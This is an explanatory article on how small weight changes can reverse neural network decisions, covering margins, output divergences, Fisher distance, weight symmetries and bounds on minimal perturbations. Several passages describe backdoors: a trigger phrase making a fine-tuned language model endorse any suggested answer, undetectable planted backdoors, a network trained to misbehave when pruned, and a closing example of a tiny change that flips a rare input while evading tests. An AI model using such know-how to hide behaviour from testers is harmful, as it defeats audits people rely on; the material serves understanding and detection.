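# Why small weight changes can make neural networks behave very differently

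## What it means for two networks to be close, and to decide alike

A neural network computes its outputs from an input and a large set of learned numbers, its weights. Developers often make altered copies of a finished network by rounding its weights to save memory or training it a little further on new data. Even when the copy's weights differ only very slightly from the original's, that closeness is a poor guide to whether the two networks will make the same decision on a given input. A tiny change to the weights can reverse a decision that a much larger change leaves alone. A network small enough to work through by hand shows both effects.

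### From weights to a decision

A neural network is a function f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ (theta) is the set of all the weights. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes this function as a chain of layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. The arrangement of the layers is the architecture. An altered copy of a network usually keeps the architecture and differs only in θ.

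The last layer produces one raw score, called a logit, for each possible output. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The decision is the output with the highest probability, which is always the output with the highest logit.

Suppose a bank uses a one-layer network to approve loan applications, refer them to a clerk, or refuse them. The network takes two features, an income score and a savings score, so it has six weights, two for each output: (1.0, 0.5) for approve, (0.7, 0.6) for refer and (0.2, 0.4) for refuse. For an applicant with an income score of 1 and a savings score of 2, the logit for approve is 1.0 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.0. The logits for refer and refuse, calculated the same way, are 1.9 and 1.0, so the network approves the loan.

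Two altered copies of the network each change one weight. In the small-change copy, the savings weight for refer is 0.7 instead of 0.6. In the large-change copy, the income weight for approve is 3.0 instead of 1.0. The weight distance, a single number for the size of the change, is 0.1 for the small-change copy and 2.0 for the large-change copy.

| | Original | Small-change copy | Large-change copy |
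|---|---|---|---|
| Weight distance from original | 0 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Logits (approve, refer, refuse) | 2.0, 1.9, 1.0 | 2.0, 2.1, 1.0 | 4.0, 1.9, 1.0 |
| Probabilities | 0.440, 0.398, 0.162 | 0.404, 0.447, 0.149 | 0.853, 0.104, 0.042 |
| Decision | approve | refer | approve |
| KL divergence from original | 0 | 0.0049 | 0.46 |
| Total variation from original | 0 | 0.049 | 0.41 |

The copy that moved by 0.1 refers the applicant to a clerk, while the copy that moved twenty times as far still approves the loan. A change alters the decision only if it raises another option's logit, relative to the highest logit, by more than the gap between them. The gap between the highest logit and the next highest is called the margin, and in the original network it is only 0.1. The small change raised the logit for "refer" by 0.2, which was enough to overtake "approve". The large change put "approve" further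 ahead.

The margin also varies from input to input. For an applicant with an income score of 3 and a savings score of 0.5, the original's margin is 0.85 and the small-change copy's is 0.80, so both networks approve. The distance between the networks' weights is the same for both applicants, so we can't use it alone to predict which applicant will get a different answer.

A flip is an input on which two models' top choices differ. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) used the word for compressed language models, but counted only answers that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Including changes from one wrong answer to another would have raised their multiple-choice figures by a further 20–40%. Those changes count as flips here, because the two models still decide differently. When Dutta and colleagues compressed a 70-billion-parameter Llama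 2 model to 4 bits per weight, its answers changed most often where the margin in probability between the two leading options had been small.

A language model makes a decision at every token, which is a word or piece of a word. To count flips, a tester gives both models the same preceding text at each position, because after one differing token they would be continuing different texts. Deployed models often draw the next token at random according to its probability instead of always taking the most likely one. Two runs of the same model can then differ, so a comparison has to look at each model's whole probability distribution over next tokens.

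### How far apart two outputs are

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. For an original distribution p and an altered distribution q,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) ln( p(v) / q(v) ),

where the sum runs over the possible outputs v. For the small-change copy the three terms are 0.0372, −0.0460 and 0.0137, which add up to 0.0049 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. KL divergence is not symmetric. From the original to the large-change copy it is 0.46 nats, and in the opposite direction 0.37.

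Total variation is half the summed absolute difference between the two distributions:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(v) − q(v)|.

Total variation distance runs from 0 to 1 and equals the amount of probability that has moved from some outputs to others. For the small-change copy, it is ½ (0.036 + 0.049 + 0.013) = 0.049.

You can't tell from either number whether a particular decision changed. The large-change copy has about ninety times the KL divergence of the small-change copy, yet its decision didn't flip. In practice, too, a model's predictions can change a lot while its top choice stays the same. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared language models before and after reinforcement learning (training by reward), at token positions where their predictions differed strongly. Even there, about 30% of the trained model's top tokens were already the original model's top choice. The original model's top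 three included over 80% of them under one training recipe and over 90% under another.

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, proves that a flip requires a total variation of at least half the gap between the two highest probabilities. For the top choice to change, the old top choice's loss in probability and the new one's gain must add up to at least that gap, and neither can exceed the total variation. In the loan example the gap is 0.042, so no copy with a total variation below 0.021 could have decided differently on that applicant.

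Averaged over many tokens, total variation is close to the flip rate. Felicio measured both in 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 open language models, and the median ratio of flips to total variation was 1.05. An average total variation of 0.03 therefore suggests that roughly 3% of decisions changed. KL divergence is harder to interpret because, for small changes, it grows with the square of the shift in the logits. If the small-change copy had raised the logit for "refer" by 0.1 instead of 0.2, total variation would have halved to 0.024, while KL divergence would have fallen by three quarters to 0.0012. In Felicio's copies, the flip rate scaled with the square root of KL divergence, but the conversion factor varied about fourfold across models and texts. Felicio did not test fine-tuned models, so the close match between flips and total variation needs checking there before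 anyone relies on it.

The advantage of such output measures over weight measures depends on what one wants to predict. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small image network further on a new digit task and recorded how much of its earlier skill at classifying clothing it lost. KL divergence from the original network, measured on the new task, predicted the amount of lost skill with an R² of 0.96. The R² was 0.80 for total variation and 0.34 to 0.58 for three measures of weight change. In some runs the network lost little skill despite large weight changes, and in others it lost skill even though its weights barely changed.

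The result is strong for that network but weaker elsewhere. In Shenfeld and colleagues' language-model experiments, the figure for KL divergence fell to 0.71. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that on one of two datasets, more KL divergence often went with less forgetting, though it had only six data points for each combination of model and task. Comparing outputs is the better way to detect changed behaviour, but a single average over them can also mislead.

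### What fine-tuning does to the weights

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network, called the base model, on new data. The weight difference is the fine-tuned weights minus the corresponding base weights, usually written ΔW for a single weight matrix. It contains every change fine-tuning made to the weights, but reading those values doesn't tell us how the network's behaviour changed.

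Many developers restrict the weight difference in advance to reduce the computing resources that training needs. *LoRA* (2021) keeps a base matrix W₀ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the new matrix is W₀ + BA. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, and together they hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many.

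The rank is the number of independent directions in which the matrix can change. An update of rank one measures how much of one pattern is present in the layer's input and adds a proportionate amount of another pattern to its output. The loan network's small change has rank one because it adds a tenth of the savings score to the logit for refer. A low-rank update is limited to a few directions, but it can still alter every entry of the matrix, and the overall change can be any size.

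A trigger is a feature of the input that switches a model to a different behaviour. For image classifiers, the US standards agency NIST gives the example of a square of white pixels in its glossary entry *backdoor pattern*. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before a question makes a fine-tuned language model endorse whatever answer the user suggests, right or wrong.

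### One input, most inputs, every input

"Do these two models decide alike?" can mean three different things, and evidence for one of them is easily taken as evidence for another.

To find out whether two models agree on a particular input, it is enough to run both on it and compare their outputs. This check is easy and its result is certain for that input, but it doesn't guarantee the same result for any other input.

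More often the question is whether the two networks agree on most inputs of some kind, such as last year's loan applications. The measure is the share of those inputs on which their top choices differ, called disagreement or churn. This share depends on the chosen inputs as well as the two models. As Klabunde and colleagues point out, high agreement on one set of inputs may only mean that those inputs were easy to classify, and inputs unlike the training data tend to reveal differences.

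Two classifiers with equal accuracy can still give different answers. If each is wrong on 10% of a test set, they can disagree on anywhere from none of it to 20%, depending on whether they make the same mistakes. Dutta and colleagues found compressed language models whose accuracy stayed within two percentage points of the original, even though up to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong.

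The strictest version requires the networks to agree on every input in some range. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, call this top-1 equivalence and contrast it with ε-equivalence, which requires only that the numerical outputs always differ by less than ε. Networks can be ε-equivalent and still choose differently. For the applicant in the table, the original and the small-change copy disagree even though their logits are within 0.2 of each other. Teuber and colleagues also prove that deciding top-1 equivalence is coNP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, a common type that replaces negative values with zero, so no known method is fast for all such networks.

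Full equivalence is often unnecessary. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that most possible images are meaningless noise, whose classification nobody cares about, and proposes requiring agreement only on images that resemble a chosen set. Teuber and colleagues instead require the copy to match the original wherever the original gives its top choice a probability above some threshold, such as 90%. A 90% threshold guarantees a margin of at least ln 9, or about 2.2, so the requirement leaves out the close calls that small changes flip most easily.

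The difference between agreeing on most inputs and agreeing on every input matters when someone can choose the input. Suppose two models agree on 999 of 1,000 equally common applicant profiles. Their average agreement is 99.9%, but they always disagree on the remaining profile, and an applicant who knows which one it is can submit it on the first attempt. A tester who draws 1,000 applications at random has a 37% chance of never seeing that profile. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can alter a classifier so that no efficient tester, even with free access to query both versions, can find a single input where they differ. Average agreement is therefore the right measure when nobody is choosing inputs to exploit a difference, but it is nearly useless when somebody is.

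### The order of work

A person comparing two models can start with the distance between their weights and calculate how far a change of that size could move the logits, compared with the margins on the inputs that matter. This calculation will often show that some decisions could flip. The next step is to check for the known reasons that close models behave differently: rounding, triggers, training on narrow data, and the forgetting of earlier skills. The person can then test both models on the same inputs and inspect the weight difference for behaviour that the tests could have missed. The last step is to judge whether the two count as one decision-maker, because the answer depends on all of this evidence and on whether the purpose requires agreement on one input, on most, or on every one.

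## Measuring the distance between two sets of weights

Several formulas turn a weight difference into a single number, and they can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. Their shared weakness is that they measure the weights rather than the function the weights compute, and many different sets of weights compute the same function.

### Five measures of one change

The difference between two sets of weights can be written as one long list, δ (delta), with an entry for each weight. Its size can be measured by its Euclidean length, √(Σδᵢ²), its largest absolute entry, or the number of entries that aren't zero. The relative change divides the Euclidean length of δ by that of the base weights, often layer by layer, as in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026). Rank is computed for one matrix of weight differences at a time.

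Suppose a matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and each of its million weights is 0.02 or −0.02. Here are three ways to change it:

| | One weight changes by 1 | Every weight rises by 0.001 | Every weight changes by 0.001, up or down at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Relative change | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Largest single change | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Weights changed | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
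| Rank | 1 | 1 | almost certainly 1,000 |

The Euclidean length is 1 in every column, because changing a million weights by 0.001 each gives √(1,000,000 × 0.001²) = 1, the same as changing one weight by 1. The single change is a thousand times larger than each of the small ones, but it affects a millionth as many weights. Randomising the signs of the small changes is enough to raise the rank of the weight difference from its minimum to its maximum.

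Real fine-tuning produces similar disagreements between measures. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published language models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights hadn't changed. These updates are small by the number of weights changed, but in the four models whose update ranks they reported, the average rank was more than 99% of the maximum. A LoRA update, by contrast, can change every weight in a matrix with a rank of only 8.

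The number of changed weights also depends on how the computer stores them. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) counted the weights that changed between successive updates of a 30-billion-parameter model during reinforcement learning. In 32-bit numbers, 99.5% of the weights changed. After rounding, this fell to 2.4% in FP16 and 0.6% in BF16, two common 16-bit formats, and to 0.07% in an 8-bit format. BF16 keeps only about eight significant binary digits, so a change has to exceed roughly 1/256 of the weight's size to show up (*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, 2026). A change of 0.001 alters the stored value of a weight of 0.02, but usually not that of a weight of 1.

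Mukherjee and colleagues treated two BF16 weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, whatever their size. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead used a tolerance proportional to the weight in *The Path Not Taken*. On a newer set of models, they found that 36% to 92% of weights stayed the same after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. When they raised the learning rate, making each update larger, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. A count of changed weights is hard to interpret without knowing the number format and the tolerance.

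### Large distances between identical functions

A hidden unit is one of the intermediate values that a layer computes and passes on to the next layer. Consider a network with one input x and two hidden ReLU units:

f(x) = 1 × ReLU(2x) + 3 × ReLU(−x).

The output is 2 for x = 1 and 3 for x = −1. Listing each unit's input weight and then its output weight gives the vector (2, 1, −1, 3).

Swapping the two units changes the list to (−1, 3, 2, 1). The network now adds the same two terms in the opposite order, so every output stays the same, but the weights have moved a distance of √26, or about 5.1. Setting all four weights to zero would make every output zero but move the weights only √15, or about 3.9.

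Scaling can move the weights even further. Multiplying the first unit's input weight by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 gives the list (20, 0.1, −1, 3). Since 0.1 × ReLU(20x) equals 1 × ReLU(2x), the function is again the same, but the new weights are 18.0 away from the original ones. A larger factor would make the distance as large as we like. By contrast, raising the first unit's output weight from 1 to 1.1 moves the weights by only 0.1 but changes f(1) from 2 to 2.2.

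*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general form of both rules for a hidden layer of any width. Ten units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. Reordering works for any function the units apply, but scaling requires one like ReLU, where multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out that scaling fails for the common sigmoid and tanh functions.

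These symmetries have been known for decades, and the notes *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023) list a 1990 paper on them by Robert Hecht-Nielsen. The full set of equivalent weights is harder to describe. Ramakrishnan (2026) gave a complete description for shallow ReLU networks in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, but *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) reports no general description for ReLU networks with more than one hidden layer. A weight distance may therefore overstate the difference between two deep networks even after it is corrected for reordering and scaling.

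Some weight changes leave a network's outputs the same only because of the data used. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) describes changes to the first layer along directions in which the input data never vary. If one input feature is zero in every example, for instance, the weights that multiply it can take any value without changing the outputs. Networks that differ only in those weights can still give different outputs on a new input where that feature isn't zero.

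Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and doesn't normally reorder the units, so swaps add little to the distance between a base model and its copy. They matter much more for networks trained separately, or for a copy that somebody has disguised.

### Measuring the functions instead

Function-space distance, like KL divergence and total variation, compares outputs instead of weights. Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space*, defined its square, for two networks f and g, as

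‖f − g‖² = the average over inputs x of |f(x) − g(x)|².

In their experiments, a few hundred inputs were generally enough to estimate the distance to within a few percent.

Researchers trained a small image classifier from three random starting points and compared the networks after each pass through the training data. The three sets of weights started far apart and moved further apart, but the networks' outputs started out almost the same, changed in nearly the same way at first, and diverged only later. A weight change of a given size generally altered the outputs more early in training than later. For most of training, the passes that moved the weights further tended to change the outputs less. Distance from the starting weights was a better guide because it rose with the change in outputs, although the relationship shifted as training went on.

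In *Hyper-Representations*, Schürholt (2024) tested whether networks with similar weights also behave similarly. The networks in each group had the same architecture and task and differed only in their random seed. When Schürholt first reordered the hidden units to match as well as possible, the correlation between weight similarity and behavioural similarity ranged in strength from 0.1 to 0.78, and it was weaker for larger models and harder tasks. Adding randomly reordered versions of the networks brought the correlation close to zero. The behavioural measure compared activations inside the networks, so the test is only indirect evidence about their decisions. Schürholt concluded that changes in weights and behaviour are proportional only very near a given model.

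Both of these studies used image networks that are small by today's standards, but later work on language models suggests the same conclusion. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) described each model by the log-probabilities it gives to 10,000 texts. The squared distance between two such lists approximates the KL divergence between the models. An earlier paper, *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025), tested a token-level version of this approximation on Llama 2 and its chat version and found a correlation of 0.893 with the exact divergence.

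Kishino and colleagues then followed the Pythia language models late in their training and found that the weights kept drifting after the behaviour had largely settled. The squared weight distance from an earlier checkpoint grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, while the squared output distance grew roughly as the number of steps to the power 0.2. Ten times as many steps therefore meant about ten times the squared weight distance but only about 1.6 times the squared output distance.

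They also found a KL divergence of about 0.1 bits per byte of text between Pythia models trained from different random seeds. For 66 pairs of base and fine-tuned models, the median was 0.40. This suggests that separately trained models can behave more alike than a base model and its fine-tuned version, though the two figures come from different kinds of model and aren't a controlled comparison.

### Weighting each change by its effect

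The standard way to correct weight distance is to count changes more heavily when they affect the outputs more. *Natural Gradient Methods* (2023) derives this weighting step by step by expanding the KL divergence for a small change in the weights.

For one input x, let p(y) be the base model's probability for output y, and let q be the distribution after the weights change by δ. When δ is zero the distributions are identical, so the KL divergence is zero. The term proportional to δ is −δᵀ Σ p(y) ∇ln p(y), where ∇ lists the slopes with respect to each weight. Since p(y) ∇ln p(y) equals ∇p(y), and the probabilities always add up to 1, their slopes add up to zero and this term vanishes too. The first term left is the quadratic one:

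KL(p‖q) ≈ ½ δᵀFₓδ, where Fₓ = Σ p(y) ∇ln p(y) ∇ln p(y)ᵀ.

Averaging Fₓ over the inputs gives the Fisher information matrix, F, and

average KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ.

The Fisher-weighted distance is √(δᵀFδ).

If only one weight changes, the formula uses only that weight's own entry in F. In the loan network, this entry is the squared input feature times p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the output that the weight feeds. For the first applicant, the savings weight for "refer" has an entry of 2² × 0.398 × 0.602 = 0.96, and the income weight for "approve" has an entry of 1² × 0.440 × 0.560 = 0.25. If the savings weight changes by 0.1, the formula gives a KL divergence of ½ × 0.96 × 0.1² = 0.0048, very close to the exact 0.0049. If the income weight changes by 2.0, the formula gives 0.49 and the exact figure is 0.46, so the approximation is less accurate for this larger change.

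Zhu and colleagues prove that if a small update causes a KL divergence of at most K, its Fisher-weighted distance is at most about √(2K) and its Euclidean length is at most about √(2K/μ). Here μ is the smallest weighting F gives to any direction the update can take. With K = 0.005, the limit on Euclidean length is 1 if μ is 0.01, and 100 if μ is one in a million. If μ is zero, there is no limit, because the weights can move without affecting the outputs.

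Fisher-weighted length fixes this problem only near the base model, and *Revisiting Natural Gradient for Deep Networks* (2013) calls it a local measure. In the two-unit network, scaling the first unit by 1.01 gives a Fisher-weighted length of almost zero, because the effects of its two weight changes nearly cancel. Scaling the unit by 10 gives a large length, even though the function is still the same. Swapping the units also gives a large length without changing the function.

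The full matrix is also too big for large models, since a billion weights would need a billion times a billion entries. A common shortcut keeps only the diagonal, which has one entry per weight, but this misses how changes to a unit's input and output weights can cancel out. Another shortcut computes the slopes from the labels in the data instead of the model's own predictions. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) shows that the two versions agree when the model's predictions match the distribution of the labels, which isn't guaranteed.

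### How an average hides a rare input

Even a perfectly calculated F can hide a drastic change on a rare input, because it is an average over inputs. *First-order and second-order variants of the gradient descent in a unified framework* (2018) constructs it by averaging a separate matrix for each input. Suppose the KL divergence between a base model and a copy is 10 nats on one input in a million and zero on all the others. If the base model is practically certain of its answer to that one input, the copy gives the same answer a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Yet the input adds only 10 × 0.000001 = 0.00001 nats to the average, so the average is the same as for a copy that differs by a harmless 0.00001 nats on every input.

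In practice the problem is worse, because testers estimate F from a sample. As with the rare applicant profile, the sample can easily miss the one input that matters, and then the estimate doesn't reflect the difference at all. Function-space distance and directly measured average KL divergence fail in the same way, as does any other distance that averages over ordinary inputs.

### Tracing a model's ancestry

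Comparing weights directly works well for finding out whether one model descends from another. Separately trained networks start from different random weights, while a fine-tuned or compressed copy usually stays close to its base. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, tested this on 45 pairs of small language models using the cosine similarity of their weights, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. This measure separated every related pair from every unrelated one. The unrelated pairs included distilled models, which start from fresh weights and learn to imitate another model's outputs.

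Thakur and Khoury shuffled the hidden units of four larger fine-tuned models, which left the models' behaviour intact but made the cosine similarity lose more than 93% of its signal. Their alternative measure multiplies the output weights of each block of layers by its input weights, so that reordering and scaling cancel out. In the two-unit network, this product is 1 × 2 + 3 × (−1) = −1 before and after both changes. On this measure, Llama 2's chat version scored 0.995 against its base model. Code Llama, which had much more additional training, scored 0.336, and seven separately trained models with similar designs all scored below 0.001.

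A high similarity score is evidence that two models share ancestry, but one can still have been deliberately trained to behave differently. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) compared the language model Qwen2.5-7B with its Instruct version, which was trained further to follow instructions. All four weight-based measures scored the pair at least 0.998 out of 1.

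## Calculating how far a small change can move an output

Two models with a weight similarity of 0.998 still differ slightly. Whether that difference could reverse a decision depends on how steeply the output rises or falls with each weight, and on how closely the weight changes align with those slopes.

### Direction and length

Let f be a single output number, such as the margin on one input. The gradient g lists the slope of f with respect to every weight, so gᵢ is the rate at which f rises as weight i increases. If each weight changes by a small amount δᵢ, then

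change in f ≈ Σ gᵢδᵢ.

This is a first-order formula, meaning that it treats the slopes as constant while the weights move.

Suppose a network has a million weights, every slope has a size of 0.01, and every weight moves by 0.001. Each weight then moves the output by 0.00001, up or down. If every weight moves in the direction that raises the output, the total is 1,000,000 × 0.00001 = 10. If the weights move up or down at random, most of the contributions cancel. The sum of n random signs typically has a size of about √n, so the output moves by about 1,000 × 0.00001 = 0.01. The weight distance is 1 in both cases.

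The formula can also be written as |g| |δ| cos φ, where |g| and |δ| are the lengths of the gradient and the change, and φ is the angle between them. The cosine is 1 for a change along the gradient and typically about 1/√n for a random change to n weights, so a change along the gradient moves the output about √n times as far as a random one of the same length. This ratio is 1,000 for a million weights and about 32,000 for a billion. Tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in an image classifier's output for the same reason, an argument that *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense* (2020) restates.

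In the loan network, the margin between "approve" and "refer" for the first applicant has slopes of 1 and 2 for the two approve weights, −1 and −2 for the two refer weights, and zero for the refuse weights. The gradient's length is √10, or about 3.16, so the smallest change that closes the margin of 0.1 has a length of 0.1/3.16, or about 0.032. This change lowers the approve weights by 0.01 and 0.02 and raises the refer weights by the same amounts. The small-change copy altered a single weight by 0.1, which is about three times the length of the smallest change.

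### Chosen and random changes in real networks

*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) compares chosen changes to a language model's internal activations, not its weights, with random changes of the same length. The experiment used 72 cases in which an altered input had made the model fail. Moving the activations halfway towards those for the unaltered input raised the correct answer's margin by 2.153 and fixed 51.4% of the failures. The random changes raised the margin by 0.013 and fixed 2.8%.

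The effect of a weight change also depends on its direction. *AsFT* (2025) compared two directions of weight change in Llama 2 7B, a safety-trained language model. One was the difference between the weights with and without safety training, and the other was a direction associated with harmful fine-tuning. The weights could move much further in the first direction than in the second before the model's safety behaviour broke down. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) shifts a network's weights in worst-case directions during training, rather than random ones, to make the network less sensitive to weight changes.

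A random change moves a particular output only weakly for its size, but a large enough one can still do great damage. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, measured how much post-training had changed each weight matrix of the small language model Qwen3-0.6B, then added random changes of the same size to the base model. The base model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%. The real change produced the working instruct model, which scored 64.5% with a different prompt. One of the random changes had the same singular values as the real one, so its strength was spread over its directions in the same way, and it did just as much harm as the others.

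*Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) moved the weights of four open language models in random directions and tested them on harmful requests. Each model stayed safe within a region around its original weights but abruptly became unsafe outside it. A test with small random changes is therefore weak evidence about larger changes, and even weaker evidence about deliberately chosen ones.

### The smallest change that produces a chosen output

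Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, derive an exact formula for the smallest change to one layer that gives a network a chosen set of logits. Let z be the list of numbers entering the layer and W its weight matrix, so the layer calculates Wz and passes the result on. Working backwards from the chosen logits through the later layers shows what Wz would have to become. Call the required shift d. The weight change ΔW must then satisfy ΔW z = d, and the smallest matrix that does so is

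ΔW = d zᵀ / |z|², with length |d| / |z|.

Any other solution equals this one plus a matrix Q for which Qz = 0. Q does not change the layer's output for this input, and because it is perpendicular to the original solution, it can only add length. By the formula, a small change is enough when the required shift is small or the activations entering the layer are large.

For the first loan applicant, a tie requires lowering the logit for "approve" by 0.05 and raising the logit for "refer" by 0.05. The length of d is therefore 0.071 and the length of z is √5, or 2.24. Dividing the first length by the second gives 0.032, the same answer as before.

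The formula extends to several inputs. Z has one column of activations for each input, and D has one column of required logit shifts for each input. The smallest weight change is D multiplied by the pseudoinverse of Z, which generalizes the inverse to matrices that don't have one. If an input's logits must stay the same, its column in D contains only zeros. The rank of a product can't exceed the rank of either factor, so the rank of the weight change is at most the number of inputs whose outputs change. Changing the output for one input while preserving the outputs for all the others in the batch therefore takes a change of rank one.

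Suppose the bank also wants to keep all the logits unchanged for the second applicant, whose income score is 3 and savings score is 0.5. The smallest change that closes the first applicant's margin then has a length of 0.039 instead of 0.032, which is only about a quarter longer.

A layer can treat only a limited number of inputs separately. An applicant with scores of 4 and 2.5 has features equal to the sum of the other two applicants' features, so this applicant's logits must shift by the sum of their shifts. When the altered input's activations are a linear combination of the preserved inputs' activations, no exact solution exists, and the formula gives the closest compromise. Layers with thousands of features can treat many more inputs separately.

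The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The backward step requires the later layers to be locally invertible, so that each nearby set of logits can be traced back to activations that produce it. An ordinary ReLU unit breaks this assumption when its input is negative, because every negative input gives the same output. A backward step is still possible in some networks with ReLU units or pooling, which merges neighbouring values, but the resulting change may be larger than necessary.

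The theorem also covers only one layer at a time. Evans and Tanner found no equivalent formula for several layers. They do prove that allowing more layers to change never raises the minimum size of the change, since the extra layers can stay as they are. The formula gives the smallest change that produces one complete set of logits. Another set that also reverses the decision may need a smaller change in an earlier layer.

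Evans and Tanner tested the formula on a five-layer network that sorts points on a plane into four classes. It uses leaky ReLU units, which shrink negative values instead of removing them. They trained one layer at a time to reverse the decision on a single point, with three different penalties on the size of the change:

| Layer changed | Calculated minimum | Smallest change that reversed the decision | Largest change that didn't |
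|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.421 | 0.566 | 0.043 |
| 2 | 0.198 | 0.654 | 0.126 |
| 3 | 0.151 | 0.264 | 0.130 |
| 4 | 0.104 | 0.110 | 0.090 |
| 5 | 0.105 | 0.112 | 0.091 |

No change smaller than the calculated minimum reversed the decision. In layers 4 and 5, training produced changes within about 7% of the minimum, so the formula was nearly exact there. Reversing the decision took a change about four times as large in the first layer as in the fourth, which is another reason why a single distance for the whole network is hard to interpret.

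In a second experiment, researchers changed the label of one training point and retrained a ten-layer network. The total change in the weights shrank as they let more layers change. An update spread over many layers can therefore reverse a decision with a smaller total change than an update confined to one layer.

### Changes too small to alter a decision

A second theorem from Evans and Tanner applies to any architecture and to changes in any number of layers. It requires the Lipschitz constant L, the greatest distance the logits for a given input can move per unit of weight change. A weight change of length |δ| can then move those logits by at most L|δ|.

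The margin shrinks fastest when the highest logit falls and the next highest rises by the same amount. If the logits move a total distance of s, each of these two can move by s/√2, and the margin shrinks by √2 s. A weight change can therefore reverse a decision with margin m only if

m ≤ √2 L |δ|.

Any change shorter than m/(√2 L) is too small to alter the decision, whatever its direction.

In the loan network, L is the length of the applicant's feature list. The limit for the first applicant is 0.032, which is exactly the smallest change that produces a tie. The second applicant has a margin of 0.85, which gives a limit of 0.198. The weights of the small-change copy moved by 0.1, which is below that limit, so this distance alone proves that the copy still approves the second applicant.

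The theorem guarantees nothing about changes above the limit. For example, the large-change copy moved by 2.0, far above the limit for both applicants, but it still approves both.

Earlier bounds of this kind were much looser. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) also used the margin as its indicator, but Evans and Tanner point out that its results assume the worst case at every layer the change passes through.

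Even the newer bound can leave a wide gap. Evans and Tanner tested it on ResNet18, an image classifier they had trained to misbehave when pruned. They set a growing share of its weights to zero, smallest first. For one image with a margin of 2.55, they estimated L at about 564, so the limit was about 0.0032. Pruning 10% of the weights changed them by 0.0020, and the decision stayed the same, as the theorem predicts. The decision first changed at 17% pruning, when the weight change was 0.0914, nearly thirty times the limit. The bound doesn't determine what happens for weight changes between 0.0032 and 0.0914.

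The limit is also only as reliable as the estimate of L. Evans and Tanner estimate L by repeatedly nudging the weights, measuring how the logits respond, and adjusting the direction of the nudge until it has the greatest effect. The estimate stabilized after about ten rounds. It approaches the steepest slope at the original weights from below, so it can be too low. If the slope is steeper a little further away, the true limit is lower than the calculated one. The result is strong evidence that a decision is safe, but it isn't a proof unless L holds throughout the change.

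The language model Phi-2 doesn't meet the invertibility assumption, so Evans and Tanner replaced the exact backward step with a first-order estimate. They considered compressing the model by reducing the rank of its weight matrices, which means keeping only their strongest directions. By this estimate, outputs on the inputs they checked would stay the same down to a rank of about 1,900, compared with about 2,100 under the more cautious Lipschitz bound. They describe the first figure as a guide to sensitivity, not a formal guarantee.

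A bound is most useful before the altered model exists to be tested, such as when a developer is deciding how far to compress a network. A single bound can also cover every altered copy within a given distance. But L, like the margin, depends on the input, so the developer still has to know which inputs matter.

### A change that only a rare input reveals

The same arithmetic shows how a tiny weight change can leave ordinary behaviour untouched and reverse a decision on a rare input. Suppose a network chooses between allowing and blocking a request by calculating the margin for "allow" from three features, with weights of (2, −1, 0). It allows the request if the margin is positive. An altered copy changes the third weight from 0 to −0.04:

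| | Features | Original margin | Altered margin | Altered decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary input | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | allow |
| Rare input | (1, 1, 50) | 1 | −1 | block |

The original weights have a length of √5, or about 2.24, so a change of 0.04 is about 1.8% of that length. Tests on ordinary inputs would never reveal the change, and a Fisher-weighted distance estimated from those inputs would be zero.

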